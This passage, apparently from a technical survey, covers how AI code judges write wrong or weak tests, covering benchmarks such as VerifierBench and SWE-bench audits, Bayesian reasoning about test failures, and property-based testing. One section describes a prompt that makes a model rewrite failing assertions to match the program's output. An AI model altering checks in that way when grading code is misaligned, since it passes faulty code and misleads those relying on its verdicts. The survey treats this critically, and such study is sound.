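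Mutation testing can also give a wrong test a good score. If the only program available is the buggy one, the pair that expects 3 passes on it and also catches a mutant that returns the lower middle number. A high mutation score shows that the tests detect changes in the code, but the outputs they expect may still be wrong.

### Wrong expectations and missing inputs

In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) checked for wrong and weak tests of 895 complex Java functions. Four models, including GPT-5.4, wrote a test file for each function under four ways of prompting, which produced 14,320 files. Of these, 10,329 compiled, ran and passed. The researchers excluded the rest, including 623 that failed because an assertion contradicted what the function did. Those 623 made up 15.6% of the excluded files but only 4.4% of all files. Most of the other excluded files didn't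 compile, crashed or contained only a placeholder.

The rate is probably higher for a judge that relies on the task description. The models could read each function, and the researchers treated its behaviour as correct, so a wrong expectation meant a model had misread the code.

The passing tests had large gaps. The researchers listed unusual inputs for each function, based mainly on the types of its parameters, and checked whether the tests used them. The tests used each value of a true-or-false parameter more than 93% of the time, but an empty string or list only 38.8% of the time, a missing value (null) 34.8% and a negative number 23.8%. Some of these gaps are harmless, because the list included a negative number for every numeric parameter, whether or not the function should accept one. The analysis also couldn't determine the value of 29.3% of the inputs, so the true figures may be higher.

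Tests can reach full branch coverage and still have such gaps. If a function starts by checking whether a text is null or empty, tests can cover both outcomes of the check with an empty text and an ordinary one, without ever trying null.

Error-handling code had the weakest tests. When the researchers removed the contents of a catch block, which runs after an error, an assertion failed only 10.0% of the time. The tests scored higher on catch blocks, at 44.5%, when measured with PIT, a mutation tool for Java. But PIT could plant bugs in fewer than half of those blocks, and it counts a bug as caught even if the test just crashes.

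The tests were better at checking returned values. Changing a returned value made an assertion fail 84.2% of the time, but resetting a returned object's contents to default values did so 32.5% of the time. Planning also helped with unusual inputs. GPT-5.4's tests included null inputs 33% of the time with a plain prompt and 66% of the time when the model planned its tests first.

### Tests written from buggy code

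A judge that reads the candidate before writing tests may be reading a bug. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how much this matters. They took 318 Java methods with real bugs from Defects4J, along with the repaired versions. Eleven models wrote tests from the buggy code and, separately, from the repaired code. The researchers then ran every test on both versions:

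| Code the model saw | Tests that require the bug | Tests that reveal the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Repaired | 0.46% | 8.51% |

One of the methods, `StringUtils.equals`, compares two pieces of text. Java can store the text "abc" in several types of object, and the method should treat them all as equal. The buggy version returned false when the types differed. A model given this code wrote a test that requires false, so the repaired method fails the test.

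Given buggy versions of 318 methods, a model wrote at least one test that correct code would fail for an average of 62 methods, and at least one that revealed the bug for only 45. But most tests that passed on the buggy code were too weak to expose the bug, since about 94% of them also passed on the repaired version.

The 3.84% is well below the 8.4–16.9% that Charoosaei and colleagues found in Python projects, probably in part because their model had to revise each test until it passed.

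The models that wrote the most bug-revealing tests from repaired code also wrote the most bug-requiring tests from buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90. This is partly because some models write more tests of every kind. When Zhao and colleagues compared percentages instead of counts, the correlation was 0.72. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may recognise more of these bugs. Replacing the code in the prompt with the model's own description of the intended behaviour reduced bug-requiring tests to 2.69% and raised bug-revealing ones to 4.50%.

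Even when the model saw the correct, repaired version of a method, 37.45% of the tests it wrote failed on that version. This figure probably includes the 21.30% that didn't compile, which would leave about 16% that ran and failed.

### VerifierBench

A judge's verdict usually depends on a set of tests, and one wrong test can make it reject every correct program. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often this happens. For each of 222 tasks, a model gets the same instructions and environment as someone solving the task, then writes a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects any proposed solution. Unlike many judges that execute tests, the model writes its verifier without access to the solutions it will check.

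The researchers ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden solutions. The 1,566 correct ones included the reference solutions, versions with cosmetic changes, and solutions that took a different approach. The 3,427 wrong ones included 798 attempts to trick the verifier.

All 19 models did better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones. Their verifiers accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of correct solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of wrong ones. The benchmark's main score adds the two rates and subtracts 100, so a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. GPT-6-astra scored highest at 62.1, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 54.0 and Kimi K3 at 53.4.

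Scores also depended on the software that ran the model. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose to 66.2 in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, while GPT-5.6-sol's fell from 52.9 to 26.2 in OpenAI's Codex.

Verifier accuracy varies sharply between tasks, which these averages don't show. In the records of nine models, verifiers that rejected every solution to their task produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of false rejections. In a separate run, 75 of GPT-6-astra's 222 verifiers, about a third, rejected every solution. The full set accepted 64.0% of correct solutions and rejected 95.0% of wrong ones. Without those 75, the remaining verifiers accepted about 97% of correct solutions and rejected about 92% of wrong ones.

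Unusual solutions explain only a small part of the wrong rejections. In the main results, GPT-6-astra's verifiers accepted 69% of the reference solutions, 68% of those with cosmetic changes and 57% of solutions that took a different approach.

The 47 code tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source Python projects. The verifier has to decide whether a change to the project solves the problem. On average, the 19 models accepted 40.2% of correct changes and rejected 90.6% of wrong ones, but they differed enormously:

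| Model | Correct changes accepted | Wrong changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 79.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6-astra | 78.3% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 54.5% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.8% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0% | 93.6% |

The verifiers of 17 models accepted none of the attempts to trick them on code tasks. GPT-5.1 was one of the 17, but its verifiers also accepted none of the correct changes. A verifier that crashes or times out gets no credit, so some of the missing acceptances are crashes or timeouts rather than rejections.

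### Why self-testing missed the errors

Before submitting a verifier, the models could test it on solutions they had written themselves. For a problem in the web framework Django, GPT-6-astra wrote a verifier that rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py`. The task had no such rule, and all four correct solutions in the hidden set changed a file with that name. The model had tested the verifier on its own correct solution, but that solution changed a different file, `query.py`, so the verifier accepted it.

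More tests with changes to `query.py` would not have exposed the mistake. Testing the verifier on wrong solutions would not have helped either, because it could reject them for the wrong reason. The rule served no purpose. In three other runs, the same model wrote verifiers for this problem that accepted all four correct solutions and rejected all ten wrong ones.

Similarly, two verifiers for the plotting library Matplotlib didn't allow changes to the folder that contains its 3D plotting code, and each rejected all four correct solutions. The model's own test solutions had changed files elsewhere.

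Yin and colleagues traced the errors in 16 verifiers. In eight, including those for Django and Matplotlib, the model had tested only solutions that its mistaken rule allowed. In the other eight, all for banking and retail tasks, the model submitted the verifier even though it had never accepted a correct solution. The researchers chose these cases to explain known failures, so the sample doesn't show how common each cause is.

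Part of the problem was that models ran out of test runs, since each could run code in the task's environment only 20 times while writing a verifier. When GPT-6-astra used more reasoning effort, it reached this limit on 77 of 127 tasks, up from 4, and its overall score rose by only 0.5 points.

### Human-written tests have the same faults

Tests written by people can also be weak. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compared tests for 29 real bugs in Python projects. Tests by Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed 20 of the bugs (69%), while the projects' own tests revealed five (17.2%). Coverage was much closer across a larger set of 52 tasks, where the model's tests ran 88.5% of lines and the human tests 84.8%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

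This comparison doesn't show that the model is a better tester than people, because it saw a description of each bug and the change that fixed it, while people had written general tests without that information. Developers also tend to fix the bugs their tests catch before anyone else sees them, so recorded bugs tend to be the ones those tests missed. Even with access to the fixes, the model's tests missed nine of the bugs.

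Human-written tests can also be too strict. SWE-bench, the larger benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn, grades solutions with tests that developers wrote for their own fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for this or other reasons. The tests for one scikit-learn task required a warning with exact wording that didn't appear in the problem description. OpenAI considers the filter "likely to be overzealous" because a serious objection from any one of a task's three reviewers was enough to remove the task.

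OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, the tests for one task in the code checker pylint import a function called `get_annotation`. The description doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

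The audit covered tasks that a model often failed, so 59.4% is probably too high for the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks alone make up about 16% of the full 500. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken, because of overly strict tests, tests that checked too little, or unclear and misleading instructions.

An audit that starts with tasks models fail will mostly find tests that are too strict. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers who looked for wrong solutions that passed found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests accepted them. On another benchmark, *Veritas* found that official verifiers more often accepted wrong work, while generated ones mainly rejected correct work. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their original 267 tasks because of faults in the official materials.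 In 35 of the dropped tasks, the official verifier counted skipped tests as passes.

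## Deciding whether the code or the test is at fault

When a candidate fails a judge-written test, the code is wrong, the test is wrong, or both are. The judge can estimate how likely each case is with Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new evidence.

Suppose that half of all candidates are correct and 80% of tests are valid. A valid test never fails correct code, and it catches wrong code 40% of the time. An invalid test expects a wrong output, so it fails all correct code. It also fails 95% of wrong code, because a wrong program only occasionally makes the same mistake as the test. If a judge runs 1,000 candidates on one test each, it should see these failures:

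| | From valid tests | From invalid tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 correct candidates | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 500 wrong candidates | 160 | 95 | 255 |

In 100 of the 355 failures, the code is correct. With *C* for correct code and *F* for a failed test, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(C \mid F) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.51} \approx 0.28$$

If 20% of tests are invalid and these fail all correct code, then correct code fails a test with probability 0.2. If invalid tests also fail 95% of wrong code, and valid tests fail 40% of it, then wrong code fails with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51. One failure therefore lowers the chance that the code is correct from 50% to about 28%, so a judge that rejected every candidate after one failure would be wrong in more than a quarter of its rejections. Invalid tests cause 55% of the failures because they fail almost every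 program.

It is realistic to assume that 80% of tests are valid. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, probably about a fifth of the tests that compiled failed on the correct code that the model had seen. If only 60% of tests are valid, one failure lowers the chance that the code is correct to 39%.

More failures help if the tests make separate mistakes. But a judge that misreads the task may get all its expected outputs wrong. The table shows the chance that the code is correct after it has failed every test so far. In the "shared" columns, the tests are either all valid or all invalid:

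| Failures | 80% valid, separate mistakes | 80% valid, shared mistake | 60% valid, separate mistakes | 60% valid, shared mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 13% | 39% | 29% | 47% |
| 3 | 6% | 47% | 21% | 51% |

When the tests share a mistake, further failures make the code look more likely to be correct. One misreading of the task can easily cause three failures, whereas three valid tests would all catch a wrong program only about 6% of the time. The 6% figure assumes that each valid test catches the bug independently. If a bug makes a program fail either all the tests or none of them, the chance stays at 28% however many tests fail. Shared mistakes are common. In VerifierBench, most false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task.

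### Checking the test itself

A judge can check whether a test is valid before counting a failure against the code. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) defines a test as valid if its input is legal and its expected output is what every correct program would return. Its example is a function that finds the next palindrome, a number that reads the same backwards. A test with the input "apple" is invalid because the input must be a number. A test that expects 122 for the input 120 is also invalid, because the correct output is 121.

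The input is usually easier to check. The judge can compare it with the limits in the task, or write a small validator program to do so. If correct programs could reasonably return different outputs, as with the median of an empty list, the judge should drop the test or accept any of those outputs.

The judge can check a test's expected output by predicting it several times and taking a vote. UTDebug, a debugging system by Prasad and colleagues, asks a model for eight predictions, each with written reasoning, and discards the test unless about half of them agree. In one experiment, Qwen2.5 7B repaired 37.5% of a set of faulty Python programs with voting and 26.2% without it. Voting mainly removes occasional slips and is less useful when the model consistently misreads the task.

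Voting matters most for tests that try to expose a bug, because unusual inputs often have outputs that are hard to predict. To measure this trade-off, the researchers used 170 faulty programs that already passed between 50% and 95% of their tests. They asked models either for any valid test or for one that the faulty program would fail. They also trained models for the second task with a method called UTGen:

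| Model and method | Input reveals the bug | Expected output is right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, any valid test | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, failing test | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained with UTGen | 42.0% | 58.0% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, any valid test | 25.3% | 47.3% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, failing test | 52.0% | 48.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained with UTGen | 56.1% | 59.2% | 34.7% |

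When the 7B model tried to write tests that the code would fail, it found more inputs that exposed bugs but got more of the expected outputs wrong, so the number of useful tests hardly rose. The 32B model found twice as many such inputs without losing accuracy, which suggests that the trade-off is weaker for stronger models. GPT-4o didn't show the trade-off either, but only a third of its tests had both an input that exposed a bug and the right output. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones should do better.

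UTGen's training examples came from programming problems with trusted solutions. A model added bugs to each solution and proposed test inputs, and the researchers kept the inputs on which the buggy and trusted programs gave different outputs. The trusted program supplied the expected output, and the model wrote an explanation of how to reach it. The researchers then fine-tuned the test writer on these explanations and tests.

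CURE, a 2025 system, trains one model to write both programs and tests. It uses supplied tests to identify the model's correct programs, then rewards a new test when those programs pass it and the incorrect ones fail. A test that expects a wrong output earns no credit for rejecting incorrect programs if the correct ones fail it too.

UTDebug has a second safeguard against tests that are still wrong. In each round it writes several tests (three in the main experiments) and shows the model one that the program fails. It keeps the revised program only if it passes that test and the pass rate on the whole set improves; otherwise, it goes back to the earlier version. Without this check, the share of repaired programs in the same experiment fell from 37.5% to 34.4%.

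Qwen2.5 32B repaired 45.3% of the 170 harder programs with UTGen's tests, 32.9% with only its own written criticism, and 22.9% with tests written without looking at the faulty program. Those last tests probably let buggy programs pass, which ended the repair too early.

### Running the failed test on another program

Running a failed test on another program can help show whether the test is valid. In the opening example, the code has a 28% chance of being correct after one failure. If the judge runs the same test on a second candidate and that candidate passes, the chance that the first is correct falls to about 2%. If the second candidate also fails, the chance rises to about 44%. A pass suggests that the test is valid, because almost every program fails an invalid test.

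Checking a test against the candidate programs works only if the mistakes in the programs and the test are unrelated. A shared mistake can make a wrong test look valid or a correct one look wrong. If every candidate takes the upper middle number as the median, they all fail a test that expects 2.5 for [1, 3, 2, 5], and the judge may discard the test that exposes their mistake.

Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, built this kind of cross-check into a tool that looks for disagreements between a program and its documentation. A language model lists the behaviours that the documentation promises and writes a test for each. If any test fails on the existing code, the model writes a new version of the method from the documentation alone. The tool then runs all the tests on the new version:

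| Existing code | Regenerated code | What the tool concludes |
|---|---|---|
| passes | passes | The test shows no disagreement |
| fails | fails | The test is probably wrong, so the tool ignores it |
| fails | passes | The code probably disagrees with the documentation |
| passes | fails | The regenerated code is suspect, so the tool reports nothing for this method |

One Java method checks whether a text starts with any of several prefixes. According to its documentation, the method ignores case, but the code was case-sensitive. A test that expects "HELLO world!" to start with "hell" fails on the existing code and passes on the regenerated code, so the tool reports a disagreement. If the model writes a test that wrongly requires the text to start with every prefix on the list, the test fails on both versions and the tool ignores it.

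The researchers tested CASCADE on 71 real disagreements and the 71 corrected versions, using GPT-4.1 mini. Reporting every failed test produced 41 correct reports and 27 false alarms. The full cross-check reduced false alarms to two, but it also reduced correct reports to 15, so the share of real disagreements found fell from 59% to 21%. Both remaining false alarms came from a wrong assumption shared by the test and the regenerated code, where the documentation was unclear.

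Most test failures were poor evidence that the code was at fault. On average, 2.4 tests per method failed on the existing code, and 2.0 of those also failed on the regenerated code. False alarms also matter more when real faults are rare. In a set where only 10% of methods had a disagreement, 39% of the tool's reports were correct.

A code judge could use the same procedure by writing its own solution from the task description and running the failed tests on it. But a judge that rejects a program only after this check will let many wrong programs through, as CASCADE did.

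### Judging all the candidates and tests together

B4, a method by Chen and colleagues, extends this reasoning to a whole table of candidates and tests. It uses the same four rates as the opening example: the share of correct programs ($\theta_x$), the share of valid tests ($\theta_y$), and the chances that a wrong program passes a valid test ($\theta_1$) or an invalid one ($\theta_0$).

Like CodeT, B4 groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. For each group, it supposes that these are all the correct programs and that the tests they pass are all the valid ones. With known rates, the score for this explanation would be

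$$\theta_x^{n_x}(1-\theta_x)^{N-n_x}\;\theta_y^{n_y}(1-\theta_y)^{M-n_y}\;\theta_1^{a}(1-\theta_1)^{b}\;\theta_0^{c}(1-\theta_0)^{d}$$

The group contains $n_x$ of the *N* programs and passes $n_y$ of the *M* tests. The other programs pass the supposedly valid tests *a* times and fail them *b* times. They pass the supposedly invalid tests *c* times and fail them *d* times.

In the earlier table of five median functions, A, B and C passed three tests, while D and E passed all four. One explanation is that D and E are correct and all four tests are valid. Another is that A, B and C are correct, the fourth test is invalid, and two wrong programs passed it. At the opening example's rates, the first explanation is about 22 times as likely, because wrong programs pass invalid tests only 5% of the time. If that rate were above about 24%, which is plausible for a bug this common, the second explanation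 would be more likely.

The four rates are unknown, so B4 averages over a range of plausible values, giving more weight to some than to others. The choice of weights can change which programs win. With the weights in Chen and colleagues' worked example, A, B and C win by about 1.9 to 1. With one setting from their experiments, under which wrong programs are extremely unlikely to pass invalid tests, D and E win by more than 300,000 to 1.

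Chen and colleagues checked this assumption on HumanEval with five models and found that the rate was usually close to zero. On problems with both right and wrong candidates, B4 picked correct programs 6% to 7.5% more often than CodeT on average, in relative terms. On the hardest contest problems in the APPS collection, the share of correct choices rose from 17.3% to as much as 25.2%. These gains were measured on older models. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the assumption can fail when a model misinterprets a problem.

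Since more exact calculation rarely changes B4's choices, improvements have to come from better assumptions or better evidence. Cai describes two later systems that try this. ZeroCoder can use a small set of labelled examples to adjust B4's assumptions during training, and BACE anchors its estimates to the worked examples in the task.

### Changing the test to match the code

A judge can make any failure disappear by changing the expected output. In *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tell a model to repair failed tests this way. If an equality check fails, the model must replace the expected value with the program's output, which the prompt calls the "correct value". If a true-or-false check fails, the model must change "assert true" to "assert false" and leave everything else unchanged.

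This is reasonable for Wang and colleagues, who wrote tests for benchmark solutions that they treated as correct. A judge can't assume that the code it scores is correct. If it followed these instructions for the faulty median function, it would change the expected value from 2.5 to 3 and then accept the code.

A judge can safely make the other repairs in the same prompt, such as renaming a duplicate test or adding a type conversion so that the test compiles, because they don't change what the test requires.

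### Veritas and tests written in advance

Some judges have to write their tests before any candidate exists, so they can't compare programs. Veritas, by Zhang and colleagues, tries to prevent bad tests by giving a coding agent better instructions. It adds an evidence header, nine authoring rules and, for some tasks, a library of rules from fields such as banking to an existing agent, OpenCode.

The evidence header lists what the verifier can observe when it runs. For SWE-bench Verified, that is the repository after the proposed change. Every check must be based on something in the list. If the task requires something the verifier can't observe, the agent must leave it unchecked instead of inventing a substitute.

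Under the authoring rules, the agent must judge results rather than implementation details, reject work that only looks finished, and always deliver a file that loads. It must use the weakest comparison that still separates right from wrong solutions. For example, a test should usually check an error's type, not the exact wording of its message. The agent must consider whether an equivalent solution, written differently, would pass.

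The researchers measured how well the verifiers agreed with official verdicts using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A perfect verifier scores 1, and one that always gives the same verdict scores 0. Missing verdicts were counted as errors.

On 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Veritas scored 0.720, while seven plain coding agents using the same model scored between 0.396 and 0.693. If a third of the solutions were correct and the verifier accepted a third, a score of 0.720 would mean it judged about 88% of them correctly. Veritas's lead over the best plain agent could be chance, since repeated runs on another benchmark differed by up to 0.083. With GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's own agent outscored Veritas, 0.720 to 0.692.

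On this benchmark, the evidence header helped mainly by producing verifiers that worked. Without it, the score in a separate run fell from 0.741 to 0.579, and the number of solutions without a verdict rose from 15 to 46. Among solutions that got a verdict, agreement fell only from 0.807 to 0.779.

False rejections remained the main problem on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Veritas's verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, although just seven of 189 attempts had no verdict. They rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing. Zhang and colleagues don't give a similar breakdown for SWE-bench Verified.

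One Terminal-Bench task shows how hard it is to write a verifier that is neither too strict nor too lenient. The task is to find certain positions in protein sequences, and only one answer is correct. A plain agent writing a verifier guessed a rule from the examples and built it in, so its verifier rejected the correct answer. With the same model, Veritas produced a verifier that checked only the answer's format and whether each position contained the right kind of amino acid. This verifier accepted the correct answer but would also accept a wrong answer that met those conditions.

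### Giving no verdict

In a case like the protein task, the most accurate verdict would be "not determined". A judge should abstain when a wrong verdict would probably cost more than passing the decision to a person or running more tests. Let *p* be the chance that the code is correct, and suppose that both kinds of wrong verdict cost 1. Rejecting the code then has an expected cost of *p*, and accepting it costs 1 − *p*. If abstaining costs *c*, the judge should abstain when

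$$c < \min(p,\, 1-p)$$

Suppose *c* is 0.3. In the opening example, the judge should reject the code after one failure when 80% of tests are valid, because *p* is 0.28. When only 60% are valid, *p* is 0.39 and the judge should abstain. The judge should require stronger evidence before rejecting code when false rejections are especially harmful, as in a tool that comments on developers' code.

Abstention is useful only if the judge reports it separately from its verdicts. CASCADE has just two results, so a method that passed every test gets the same "negative" as one whose tests never compiled. If a training system treated abstentions as rejections, it would penalise programs without evidence for or against them. It could leave those attempts out instead.

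Users also need to know how often a judge abstains, since a judge can look accurate by deciding only the easy cases. On Terminal-Bench, a plain agent called pi had the highest agreement of any system on the attempts it judged, with a kappa of 0.671. But it gave no verdict on 67 of the 189 attempts, and counting those as errors reduced its score to 0.048. That method treats a deliberate abstention the same as a crash, so it doesn't reward a judge for abstaining when uncertain. Reporting the share of attempts judged alongside the accuracy on them shows how selective a judge is without counting abstentions as errors.

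## Property-based tests and fuzzing

A judge can test code against a property, a rule that must hold for every legal input, such as "the output is in order". The judge then does not need to work out the expected output for each input. A testing tool generates many inputs and checks the property on each one. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced such a tool for Haskell, and Hypothesis is a similar library for Python.

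Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, define the goal of such a test as

$$\forall x \in X:\ \text{pre}(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x))$$

For every legal input *x*, the property *P* must hold for *x* and the program's output *f(x)*. There are usually far too many inputs to try them all, so the test checks a random sample.

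### Testing a sorting function

The tester, or the judge, writes a generator that produces inputs and a check that the property holds. For a function that sorts whole numbers, the test in Hypothesis could be:

```python
from collections import Counter
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_sort(xs):
    ys = my_sort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
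    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)
```

The `@given` line is the generator. It produces lists of integers, including empty lists and lists with repeated numbers, and Hypothesis tries 100 of them by default. The first assertion requires the output to be in order, but a function that always returns an empty list would pass that check alone. The second assertion requires every number to occur as often in the output as in the input. Only a correctly sorted list satisfies both, so the judge doesn't have to write the expected output for each input.

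*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a subtler bug, in a sorting function that takes the first number in the list, sorts the smaller and larger numbers separately, and loses any other number equal to the first. It turns [7, 3, 7, 9] into [3, 7, 9], which is in order but missing a 7.

When Hypothesis finds a failing input, it shrinks the input by trying simpler versions, such as shorter lists and smaller numbers, and keeping those that still fail. Here it could reduce the list to [0, 0], which would make the cause much easier to see.

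A good property for the median is harder to find. One candidate is that at least half the numbers are no larger than the median and at least half are no smaller, but the faulty function that returns the upper middle number satisfies this for every list. The metamorphic relation about changing signs exposes the fault, and the testing tool could shrink the failing input to [0, 1].

### Fuzzing and differential fuzzing

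Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes and endless loops. It needs neither expected outputs nor properties, but it can't detect a program that finishes normally with a wrong answer. Many fuzzers are coverage-guided, which means they record which code runs on each input and favour inputs that reach new code.

Differential fuzzing runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) classifies random differential testing as a form of property-based testing, where the property is that both programs behave alike. This kind of testing can detect wrong answers, but only where the programs don't share the mistake.

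When a task is to rewrite existing code without changing its behavior, a judge can test the new version against the original. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) runs both versions of a function on 2,000 inputs and rejects the new one after a single mismatch.

*DIFUZZI* (2026) compares candidates with a reference solution. A language model writes the input generator, and the system checks that it turns each of 100 random byte sequences into a legal input. If any check fails, the model uses the errors to repair the generator. If no version passes within three attempts, the system does not score the candidates.

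Property-based tests can reveal many bugs that ordinary fuzzing can't. Naziri and colleagues used a coding agent to write such tests for ten programs, including databases and compilers, and reported 180 bugs. Only 24 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or endless loops, and the other 156 were wrong results. One test generated three short strings, used the database ArangoDB to replace one with another inside the third, and compared the result with Python's. When the text to search was empty, ArangoDB returned null instead of an empty string.

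Fuzzers are still better at finding crashes. In 12 hours on two compilers, the specialised fuzzer MetaMut found 23 crashes and the agent's tests found four, with none in common.

### Why random inputs miss rare bugs

If a share *q* of generated inputs triggers a bug, the chance of finding it in *n* independent tries is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

Suppose a generator makes lists of five numbers, each picked at random from a million equally likely values. A list contains ten pairs, and each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of matching, so about one list in 100,000 has a repeated number. Testing 100 lists has only about a 0.1% chance of exposing the sorting bug above, and reaching 95% would take about 300,000 lists. If the generator picks from the digits 0 to 9 instead, about 70% of lists contain a repeat, and the bug shows up almost at once.

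Jing and colleagues measured how well models design such generators. They planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, chosen so that generic random inputs would almost never trigger them. Each of the 100 problems contained one or more bugs, and the model had to infer the correct behaviour from the documentation. When told to use Hypothesis, nine models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2% with that instruction but only 39.3% when asked simply to write a failing test, because it usually stopped after the first bug.

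A judge that only accepts or rejects code needs to find just one bug to reject it. Opus 4.8 did this about equally well with both prompts, finding at least one bug in 95.2% of problems with Hypothesis and 96.5% without it. A candidate with a single rare bug would be a harder test, since most of these problems gave the model several chances to find a bug.

The models also failed for different reasons with and without Hypothesis. In a sample of failures without it, 59% came from wrong expected values and 32% from trying too few inputs. With Hypothesis, 31% came from filters that discarded the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and another 31% from generators that covered too narrow a range of values. Writing properties reduces the problem of wrong expected values, but the judge then has to write a generator that produces the inputs needed to expose the bug.

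### How often model-written properties are right

In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, Vikram, Sunshine and Lemieux (2023) gave models the documentation for 40 functions from ten Python libraries. They ran each test 1,000 times and blamed any failure on the test, because they assumed a false property was more likely than a bug in the library. In the best setup, GPT-4 listed properties and then wrote a test for each. About 42% of those tests ran without errors and always passed. To see what the tests could detect, the researchers altered the functions' outputs to violate documented properties. GPT-4's tests caught violations of only 20.5% of the 200 properties.

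Later systems can run their tests and revise them. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) used an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to search 100 Python packages for bugs. The agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties, ran tests and investigated every failure before reporting it. Its 984 reports cost an average of $5.56 each.

The researchers reviewed 50 reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be valid and worth reporting. The sample came from the 80% of reports that a model had scored highest, so the shares for all 984 reports are probably lower. Of the 21 reports with the top score on a later scale, 18 were valid. One valid report concerned a NumPy function that should never return negative numbers but sometimes did because of rounding errors. In another case, the agent expected a function that calculates the date of Easter to always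 return a Sunday. It sometimes didn't, but the maintainers said this was intended because the function supports different calendars.

Naziri and colleagues ran almost the same agent with the newer Claude Opus 5. They checked a sample of 30 distinct test failures, and nine (30%) were real faults. Before reporting bugs to maintainers, they had a model discard false alarms, and they read the remaining cases themselves. Of the 180 bugs the researchers reported, maintainers confirmed 109, including 44 that other people had also reported, and rejected three. The rest were awaiting a response.

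A judge that rejected code after any failed property would therefore have been wrong about 70% of the time on this software. The rate should be lower for newly generated code, because more of it is faulty, but a judge still needs to investigate each failure.

### Properties as feedback and reward

*Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (He, Chen et al., 2025) presents PGS, a system that uses properties to help a model repair its own programs. One model writes the program and another proposes five properties and 64 inputs per round. PGS discards any property that contradicts the examples supplied with the task. It then runs the program, picks the failing input with the fewest tokens, and shows it to the first model along with the violated property.

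A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model solved 64.4% of LiveCodeBench problems before feedback on failing inputs and 76.5% after up to five rounds of it. The next-best method reached 73.6%. In a preliminary experiment on the benchmark's easy problems, one round of feedback improved accuracy by 13.2 percentage points with the shortest failing input and by 9.1 with the longest.

The same experiments suggest how PGS's properties would perform in a judge. Before any repairs, 25.3% of the programs gave wrong answers. Adding the property checks exposed about half of these and didn't change the share of programs that passed. A judge using these checks would have missed the other half, but apparently wouldn't have rejected any correct programs. It might do worse on tasks without examples, because it couldn't use them to filter out false properties.

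Property tests can also find bugs that ordinary tests miss. Holloway, Wang and colleagues (*Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*) ran model-written property tests on programs that had passed a benchmark's unit tests. The programs came from three models, and between 2.8% and 15.3% failed. On MBPP+, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that had also passed the hidden tests failed. Some of these failures may come from false properties.

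*Option-GRPO* (2026) uses property tests in the training reward for code that calls unfamiliar software libraries. A program earns 0.7 for producing the right type of output, and 1.0 if it also passes the property tests. The system generates these tests automatically, mostly from the libraries' type annotations, which state what kind of data a function takes and returns. The tests check, for example, that the output has the right shape and stays the same when the program runs again. A program can pass both checks and still calculate the wrong number, so the reward also includes a bonus for agreeing with other attempts.

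### Common faults

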